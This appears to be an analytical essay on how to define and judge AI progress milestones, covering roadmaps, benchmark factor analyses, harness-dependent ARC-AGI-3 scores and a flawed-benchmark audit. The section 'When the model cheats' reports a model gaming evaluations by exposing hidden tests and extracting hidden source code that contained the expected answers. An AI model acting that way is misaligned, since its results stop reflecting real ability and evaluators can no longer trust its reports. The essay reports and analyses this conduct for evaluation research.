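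GoodAI thought that researchers couldn't skip to a skill in the middle of the roadmap, because the system would lack the earlier skills it was supposed to build on. It therefore still counted chess and checkers as open problems, since the programs that played them had not learned them gradually from simpler skills.

Language models learned language and a great many facts by predicting text, without lessons arranged in Piaget's order. GPT-4 had the facts that GoodAI was willing to postpone, but it could not store new long-term memories, an ability close to what GoodAI wanted at the beginning. GPT-4 was far from Stage 4, so the roadmap could still be right about what a human-level system needs. But a system can evidently learn much of the later material without first acquiring the earlier abilities.

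GoodAI had raised this possibility itself when it asked what would happen if agents with different designs discovered skills in different orders. It also pointed out that a fixed order of lessons can hide better solutions, since a child who has learned to walk will walk every time and may never discover a faster way to travel. Even children don't all follow the same sequence, as some healthy babies walk without ever having crawled. The roadmap could still be a good plan for teaching one system, but using it to forecast the whole field requires assuming that every route to AGI passes through the same points in the same order.

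### A map of early warnings

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) used dependencies for a different purpose. They wanted to give governments and the public early warning of large changes in AI. They called the warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. They reasoned that some capabilities unlock many others, so researchers would know what to watch if they could identify the next such capability in advance. For example, neural networks with many layers, and an efficient way of training them, arguably made possible the unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

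The method is to collect milestones from experts, draw arrows between them, and pick out the milestones on which many others depend. Cremer and Whittlestone tried it on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Their definition is less demanding than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

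Cremer and Whittlestone took their milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts. According to *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop version of the work, fourteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers directly for milestones toward human-level AI, because nobody has expertise in that. Cremer instead asked the experts about the limits of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), including what it would never be able to do. Each limitation became a milestone, so if an expert said that deep learning could not reason about causes, causal reasoning went on the list.

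The resulting list has 34 items of very different kinds. It includes interpretability, which is people's ability to understand a network rather than something the network does, and conscious perception, for which there is no agreed test. Some entries overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept the experts' own terms. For example, continual learning and learning from a constantly changing stream of data are separate items, though it is hard to imagine a system that could do one and not the other.

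In the second step, an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group that wants a stricter map can draw arrows only where B is impossible without A. In the workshop version, Cremer and Whittlestone used a weaker meaning, that progress on A only makes progress on B more likely.

In the third step, they looked for milestones with many outgoing arrows. A milestone can also qualify as a bottleneck if it is the only way to reach something important. They proposed three canaries.

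- **Variable binding** is the ability to use a placeholder, as when x stands for any number in an equation. Cremer and Whittlestone group it with the ability to represent a scene or sentence abstractly and separate its parts. They thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rest on it.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and revise. Their arrows lead from it to continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old information, drawing analogies, and acting where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The last of these shows the reasoning behind the arrows. An agent can't work out which of its earlier actions paid off unless it has some record of them.
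- **Positing unobservables** is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Someone who sees a hand move toward a cup infers that its owner wants a drink. On the map this ability depends on forming abstract concepts and leads to reasoning about causes.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the 25 interviews support the list of limitations but not the connections between them. They acknowledge this and present the map as an illustration of what their method could produce. For a full version of the map, a varied group of experts would debate the arrows and vote where they couldn't agree. In the workshop version of the paper, Cremer and Whittlestone call their map one of many possible ones.

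The choice of canaries also depends on small decisions. The workshop version has only two, and the 2021 version adds positing unobservables. Merging continual learning with learning from changing data would remove one of flexible memory's arrows, although nothing about AI would have changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect such revisions and note that newly discovered connections could turn other milestones into canaries.

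Their map was not meant to give a complete sequence, and it falls far short of one. They explain eleven of its arrows in words, and these arrows connect twelve abilities. Twelve abilities can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and even if all eleven arrows mark strict requirements, roughly 1.1 million of those orders remain possible.

A canary can still be useful without a complete sequence, but only if enough time passes between the warning and what follows. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that unlocking one capability could bring the next ones very quickly. They would rather watch some capabilities that turn out not to matter than miss one that does, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. They also worry that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

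### Checking the arrows against events

We can now compare parts of the map with what has happened since 2021. By August 2025, AI was far more advanced in mathematics than in continual learning, as GPT-5's scores show.

Mathematical reasoning arriving before continual learning fits the map, but the reverse order would too. The arrows that Cremer and Whittlestone explain lead from variable binding to mathematical reasoning, and separately from variable binding through flexible memory to continual learning. None connects mathematics with continual learning. If the arrows are strict requirements, variable binding comes first and mathematics can come second, third or last of the four, so it precedes continual learning in two of the three possible orders. Mathematics might have arrived early because its answers are easy to check, which makes it easier to train for, rather than because of any dependency.

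A better test is to look for a system that has one ability but lacks another that the first supposedly requires. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that drawing analogies requires flexible memory, because a system has to retrieve representations of earlier observations to compare them. GPT-5 stored no long-term memories, yet it earned seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes inferring a rule from a few examples. Inferring a rule this way is close enough to drawing an analogy to cast some doubt on the claim that analogy requires flexible memory.

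A defender of the map can reply that GPT-5 does have flexible memory, though only a temporary kind, because it can retrieve and reuse anything in its current session. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it changes the forecast. If flexible memory has already arrived in this form, continual learning did not arrive with it, and the canary was little help in predicting how long continual learning would take.

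Variable binding is even harder to check, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't score it separately. A researcher could infer from GPT-5's success at algebra that it can bind variables, but that inference assumes algebra requires variable binding, so the same success can't also be evidence for that requirement.

If an arrow from milestone A to milestone B means that B requires A, one clear case of a system reaching B without A refutes it, but no number of systems that reached A first can prove it, because the next system might reach B another way. The arrow might instead mean only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, and then a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Testing this weaker claim would require checking many pairs of milestones to see whether progress on the later one usually sped up after the earlier one was reached. With a few dozen milestones and companies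 that copy one another's methods, there may not be enough independent cases.

### A single ladder

Dependencies between milestones allow many possible orders, so forecasters often rank milestones by difficulty instead. They put the easiest first and assume that a better system is one that has got further along the same list.

The social scientist Louis Guttman gave this idea an exact form in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. Five items can produce 32 patterns of passes and failures, but only six fit a given order of difficulty: no passes, the easiest item alone, the easiest two, and so on up to all five. A system that passes the fourth item but fails the second doesn't fit. A single dependency between two of the five items still allows 24 patterns, because it excludes only the eight in which a system passes the dependent item without the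 one it requires.

On a true Guttman scale, a forecaster could tell from the number of milestones a system has passed exactly which ones it has passed and which comes next. Without such a scale, a score of three out of five could mean any of ten different combinations of milestones.

The history of AI can fit a ladder without showing that the milestones had to come in that order. If we set a pass mark of five out of ten for each ability that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, GPT-4 passes general knowledge and reading and writing. GPT-5 passes both of these plus mathematics, reasoning and hearing. These results fit a ladder, but so would any series of models in which each one keeps what the previous one could do and adds something. If OpenAI had solved long-term memory before mathematics, the results would have fitted a different ladder just as well.

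Testing whether milestones have a single order of difficulty requires comparing test-takers that didn't develop from one another. A five-year-old remembers what happened yesterday but can't do calculus, while GPT-5 can do calculus but stores no memories overnight. Each passes an item that the other fails, so no single order fits both people and language models. Language models alone might still share one, and comparing models from different developers would show whether they do.

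### How much one factor explains

Researchers have looked for a common dimension by applying factor analysis to tables of benchmark scores. The share of variation that one factor explains measures how much of the difference between models a single number per model could capture.

The estimates vary widely, but all are substantial. Krakauer found the highest, 90%, on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that a general factor accounted for about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the data from its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component captured about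 half of the variation.

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the analyses used different methods and tests. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. Krakauer's five benchmarks leave less room for disagreement than a collection that also includes video, games and operating a computer.

Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of DeepMind's list of faculties, and colleagues analyzed 29 models in 2023 and found several related factors, including comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, rather than one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension explained the largest share, 33% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning. A general ability could underlie factors that correlate this strongly, so the disagreement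 is partly about how to describe the same kind of data.

In *AI Cartography*, the most detailed analysis so far, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard for openly available models. In one structure, a single general ability explains everything the tests have in common. In another, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest. They chose a combination in which a model's answer depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to that benchmark.

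They tested each structure on held-back answers. One measure was the chance that the fitted structure would rate a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. It was 0.90 for the single general factor and 0.95 for the combination. Separate abilities with no general factor also reached 0.95, but they fitted the correlations between questions less well. These data therefore support a general factor, but it doesn't fully explain the results on its own. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grow, progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another, which shouldn't happen if every model is moving up the same scale.

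Release dates inflate many of these correlations, as the previous section explained for Krakauer's data. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high across categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a better test of whether benchmarks agree. Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard has a related problem, because many of its entries are modified copies of a few original models. The researchers adjusted for this in part of their analysis.

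Epoch AI's second component was small and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks with tools and on computers, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst called it "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Two companies working at the same time had produced models with different strengths, a kind of crossing that can't occur on a Guttman scale.

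Even a perfect single factor would not give the milestones a fixed order. Epoch AI links its index to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that gives the score to expect from a model at any point on the scale. Such a curve has the form

s(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's value on the index, d is the value at which the expected score is 50%, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose that test A has d = 140 and a = 0.2, and test B has d = 145 and a = 0.05. A model at 130 would score 12% on A and 32% on B. A model at 150 would score 88% on A and 56% on B. The weaker model finds B easier and the stronger one finds A easier. If the milestone is a score of 30%, models reach it on B first. If it is 90%, they reach it on A first, and B follows much later. So the order of two milestones can depend on the pass mark even when general ability explains every score.

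### Moravec's landscape

The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested why tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, which now work so well that people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people find it difficult because they aren't very good at it, so a machine doesn't have to be especially good to match them.

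In the 1990s he illustrated this with a landscape of human skills that slowly floods as computers grow more powerful. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, which were already under water. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are among the high peaks.

This picture contains a ladder, though it is often contrasted with one. The water has a single level, which corresponds to the general factor in benchmark scores, and it covers skills from lowest to highest. Moravec objects to measuring height by how difficult a skill is for humans. If he is right, a roadmap based on Piaget has the wrong order for machines, because it starts with the perception and movement that children master first.

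Moravec's landscape also depends on the kind of machine. He could put rote memory in the lowlands because an ordinary computer stores whatever anyone saves on it. Keeping new information after a session ends has proved much harder for language models. Holding a conversation seemed to belong with the difficult social skills, but language models learned to do it long before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Someone who used the landscape in the 1990s to predict the order of milestones would have been right about hand-eye coordination but wrong about memory and conversation.

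Moravec's paradox also draws attention to the tasks on which machines and humans differ most, which are the ones people remember. Many other tasks are easy for both, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate their difficulty for people and for machines separately, and measure how well the ratings agree. The paradox is good evidence that human intuition can be badly wrong about a particular milestone, but it doesn't show that the order of difficulty for machines is generally the reverse of the order for people.

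### Early successes and the path to the goal

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more basic objection to measuring distance by milestones. He accused AI researchers of a first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success must lie on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey a little closer to the moon, but climbing will never get it there, and measuring its height won't reveal this.

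Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in a 2021 essay, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four common fallacies she listed is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She suggested that the unexpected obstacle has often been common sense.

The objection applies to all three meanings of order. Chess came before general conversation and was easier for computers, but the search methods used to win at chess contributed little to the language models that came later. A milestone can be early and easy without being a step toward anything else. A rising capabilities index doesn't refute the objection, because it may only be a precise measurement of height in the tree. GoodAI's strict rule about chess is an attempt to answer it. The rule excludes successes that lead nowhere by counting a skill only when the system has built it from earlier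 skills and can reuse it.

General-purpose models are the best reply to Dreyfus. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Epoch AI observes that it made no sense to ask AlphaGo to do anything but play Go. But training language models on the single task of predicting the next word in ordinary text produced systems that beat specialized programs at many language tasks. When one system can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, an improvement to the underlying model can improve all of these abilities together. The successes in Dreyfus's examples were not linked in this way.

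How strong this reply is depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

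Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming and tool use didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on industry-specific training material, which would be hard to explain if improvements spread freely. But training on this material might still carry over to other tasks.

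A good test would check whether more generally capable models also do better on a benchmark for some unusual ability that nobody has trained models for. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult to arrange, because people outside the companies don't know what was in the training data. If the scores did rise together, Dreyfus's comparison would be much weaker. If they didn't, developers could still keep improving their models on every ability they paid to train, and the order in which models reached the milestones would depend largely on which abilities developers chose to fund.

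## Deciding whether a milestone has been passed

Changing the pass mark can change which of two milestones comes first, and the pass mark is only one of the things to settle before announcing that a system has reached a milestone. Even a milestone that looks clear in advance can turn out to be vague. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes one such case. Its author predicted in January that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After a run of news about theorems proved by AI, the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but the outcome turned out to be more ambiguous when the author scored it.

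### Newman's four criteria

In 2023, Steve Newman, the software engineer who writes Second Thoughts, set out four criteria for a good milestone. People should be able to evaluate it easily and without dispute. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should measure the ability itself rather than a proxy. And it should rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy its wording but miss its point.

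The bar exam doesn't directly measure whether a system can practice law. GPT-4 could pass it, in Newman's view by drawing on a huge library of training material, but it lacked lasting memory, dependable long reasoning and the ability to stick to known facts, all of which a practicing lawyer needs. Newman notes in *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, the longer first version of his essay, that passing this or other human tests is a sign of such abilities in people but not necessarily in machines. Exam questions also supply the facts of each case, which makes the marking fair but removes much of the difficulty of legal work, where lawyers have to find out the facts from clients and documents.

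Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of odd little stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations written by a program called Racter. Its publication in 1984 would meet the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction". But Racter was simple and had none of the abilities that an author normally needs, and the book interested people only because a computer had written it. The Turing test has the same weakness. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of a contest's judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges could excuse its poor grammar and ignorance.

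Looking for a better test, Newman proposed giving an AI a random sample of open issues from open-source software projects and setting a target percentage for it to resolve. Issues are faults to fix and improvements to make, and many projects list them publicly. They range from a typo in an error message to work that would take experts years, and each project's maintainers already decide which changes to accept. The target would have to be well below 100%, because some maintainers refuse unsolicited changes and some issues are requests for things the maintainers don't want. Requiring only one accepted change would be too easy, since a program that corrects spelling could manage it.

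The list changes as AI improves. If an AI can resolve 600 of a project's 1,000 open issues, it scores 60%. Once people have used it to resolve those 600, it scores zero on the remaining 400, although it is just as capable. Newman calls such milestones self-polluting. A colleague, David Glazer, suggested counting the closed issues that AI had resolved without human help. This would give a rough, delayed measure of all AI tools together, but it couldn't grade a new model. Newman also considered freezing the list on a particular day, but thought this impractical because the maintainers who judge the solutions would still change and the real fixes would eventually leak into training data.

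Newman counts only two of his milestones that seem to meet all four criteria: an excellent score on the Putnam mathematics competition for university students and a robot that can do the laundry in a house it has never seen. Even the Putnam is doubtful, because he introduced it as an easier substitute for creating new theorems, which makes it a proxy. The criteria are hard to satisfy together because real work is hard to grade and changes as AI improves, while tasks that are easy to grade tend to be artificial. Newman thinks this also explains why progress on chess and the bar exam often exceeded expectations while self-driving cars kept falling short.

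### Pass marks and reliability

A pass mark should correspond to the ability people care about, but it can fail to. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* gives the example of speech recognition, where a system may come within a few percentage points of human performance on a test and still be unable to understand speech in arbitrary settings. Raising the pass mark by those few points wouldn't help much if the test used only easier recordings.

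"Human level" also depends on which humans set the standard. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This excludes people who failed the level, so the baseline represents the typical successful player, who is probably better at the game than the typical person who tried it.

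Reliability also matters. Newman wants the robot to do laundry consistently, in several different houses. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding in five houses in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But a robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and its developer can show a video of only the best one. Two people who agree on what robots have done can therefore still disagree about whether robots can do laundry, because they require different levels of reliability.

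### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The choice of harness can matter more than the pass mark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same semi-private set of games, depending on the harness.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

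| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With OpenAI's features, the effort setting has little effect on the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with those features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

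Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is a very large improvement but does not saturate the benchmark.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's. The objection is reasonable, because people playing these games remember their reasoning between moves, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning may handicap it.

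ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it needs a common interface to compare companies fairly. It now publishes both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each harness allows. Readers can then see what each score would mean, though this does not settle whether Astra passed.

More powerful tools make the question harder. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running with Strands Agents' own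 software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents has an obvious interest in this result, but if it holds up, the software around a model can change the score by about 70 points, and a milestone for this benchmark means almost nothing unless it names the harness.

### When the model cheats

A judge also has to decide what to do when a system gets the right answer in a forbidden way. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

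METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as one of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues assumed, the decision about how to treat cheating shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. That researcher was waiting for a 40-hour horizon, a milestone Sol missed under METR's usual rule but would have passed if METR had either accepted or discarded the cheating attempts.

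Marking cheating as failure makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether they could hand the work to the model. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if no shortcut had been available. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, because it gives full credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer to begin with, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

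METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may change the score without meaning to.

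The terms of this evaluation also show how hard it is to find an independent judge. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

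### Flawed tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, is close to the frozen list of software issues that Newman had thought impractical. It consists of issues that programmers had already resolved in twelve open-source projects, and it uses automatic tests in place of the maintainers. A model receives the description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. Its solution has to pass tests for the fix and others that check whether the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as an improved version, SWE-bench Verified.

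The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

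The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

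The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a model at 81% could gain only about three more points. The actual highest honest score is less certain, because a model can sometimes guess what a flawed test requires, and the problems outside the audit may have flaws too.

Models can also pass a test by remembering information that the problem doesn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly when the software's developers had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the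 original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

So the automatic tests were a poor substitute for maintainers, and the fixes leaked into training data, as Newman had feared. Flawed tests lower the scores while memorized fixes raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. If someone had set a milestone of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a model that had memorized enough of the fixes could have passed it even though an excellent programmer working honestly would probably have failed.

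OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized answers. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, so it isn't the ideal judge of whether to retire it, but Epoch AI also reviewed the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Four tests for one system

Some milestones combine several tests. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, called such a system AGI and set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass.

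| Test | What the system must do | Can anyone still run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Only by organizing a new contest |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as Winogrande | Yes, but the questions are public |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on an exam from about 2015–2020, using images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Yes, but outsiders can rarely check the training data |
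| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Yes |

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition based on the Turing test. Its organizers last held it in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the Loebner test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which judges can look for and exploit a program's weaknesses. A new contest could still meet the terms, which require only a test of the same type. Metaculus's administrators have said that the judges should be reasonably well informed.

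The original Loebner Prize contest was never a good standard. After its first round, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was resolved as "Ambiguous".

It is easy to overlook the requirement that a single system pass all four tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of them as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), but he credited a different model with each: GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. A later model might well pass all three, since new models usually keep most of earlier models' abilities, but someone would have to test it to find out.

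Metaculus tried to exclude collections of specialized programs by requiring the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while playing the game. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would…* describes a way around this. A developer could give an existing language model extra training on the exam, the schemas and the game. The resulting single network could discuss what it was doing, but the extra training might make it worse at unrelated tasks. Newman wanted to exclude degenerate solutions of this kind.

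The early terms also set a lenient standard of proof, accepting either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. Accepting a statement allows the question to be settled without an expensive evaluation, but a company's announcement could resolve it before anyone outside has tested the system.

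### Moving the goalposts

People who reject a machine's success are often accused of moving the goalposts. Newman described a cycle in which each solved task stops counting as a sign of intelligence. This cycle is also called the AI effect, and he quotes a common summary of it, that AI is "anything that has not been done yet".

The charge is fair when a critic's only objection is that we understand how the program works. No machine could meet a standard that requires its methods to remain mysterious, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. The charge is also fair when critics don't admit that they were wrong. If someone claimed that no program could pass the bar exam without understanding law, and a program then passes, they should credit it with some understanding or give up the claim, rather than move on to a harder exam without comment.

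On the other hand, a proxy can deserve to lose its standing. A pass is good evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would probably fail. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability).

Suppose that someone in 1960 thought there was a 10% chance that a new chess program could reason in general. They gave it a 90% chance of beating the champion if it could, and a 1% chance if it couldn't. A win would then raise their estimate from 10% to 91%. If they later learned that a program could win by searching through moves, they might raise the 1% to 60%, and the same win would raise their estimate from 10% to only 14%. The lower estimate is fair, because they have learned that the test is much easier to pass without general reasoning than they had believed.

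Winograd schemas became weaker evidence of understanding in a similar way. Solving one means working out what a pronoun refers to in a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The schemas were supposed to be too hard for programs that relied on statistics from large collections of text, but the OECD notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated. This doesn't prove that the successful programs understood nothing, because good enough statistics might amount to some understanding.

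A practical way to separate the two cases is to ask the critic for a task that the system fails but nearly everyone who passes the original test can do. For GPT-4 and the bar exam, the critic could suggest following a client's case for several weeks without forgetting or inventing facts. For Deep Blue, almost any reasoning problem outside chess would do. If the critic can only say that a program is "just" searching or predicting words, the program should keep its credit for passing the test. The critic should also announce the new task and its pass mark before anyone tests the next system, so the result can count against the critic's view.

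ARC Prize's treatment of Astra mostly meets this standard. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove a system was AGI, so it was consistent in saying the same about Astra. It had also expected AI to need more actions than people to solve the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation no longer held for leading models. It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. For that to be a good reason to discount Astra's score, ARC Prize would still have to name a more open-ended task that its human players could do and Astra could not.

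Companies can also change the criteria to make a milestone easier to pass. OpenAI began to dispute the ARC-AGI-3 harness after its model had scored badly, and at launch OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the 99.9% score as saturation of the benchmark. The same kind of comparison with people helps judge this case. OpenAI could point to a specific condition, the loss of reasoning between requests, that affected its models but not the human players. It also made the argument publicly before it released Astra. This is enough to justify reporting the second score, but not comparing it with older scores from the Standard harness.

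Judges should settle a milestone on its original terms, even if everyone now agrees that its tests show less than they once seemed to. Metaculus can't fairly drop the Winograd schemas from a question on which people have already made forecasts. If a single system passes all four of the question's tests, the question should resolve.

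## How many of the older milestones have been passed

Whether AI has solved most of the benchmarks that once looked impressive, as people often say, depends on which ones they count. Someone listing famous tests from memory will mostly recall those that a machine has passed, because each pass made the news. A fairer count uses a list written before the results were known, with the criteria for a pass also set in advance.

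Here, a system passes a benchmark if it scores at least 95% on a stated version of it, and passes a contest if it wins on the agreed terms. It passes a milestone described in words if people outside the company that built it can confirm that it meets the description. A system that handles a substantial share of the cases earns a partial pass. A milestone is open if the evidence suggests that systems still fail it, and undecidable if its wording sets no threshold or if nobody publishes the facts needed to judge it.

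### Four benchmarks since launch

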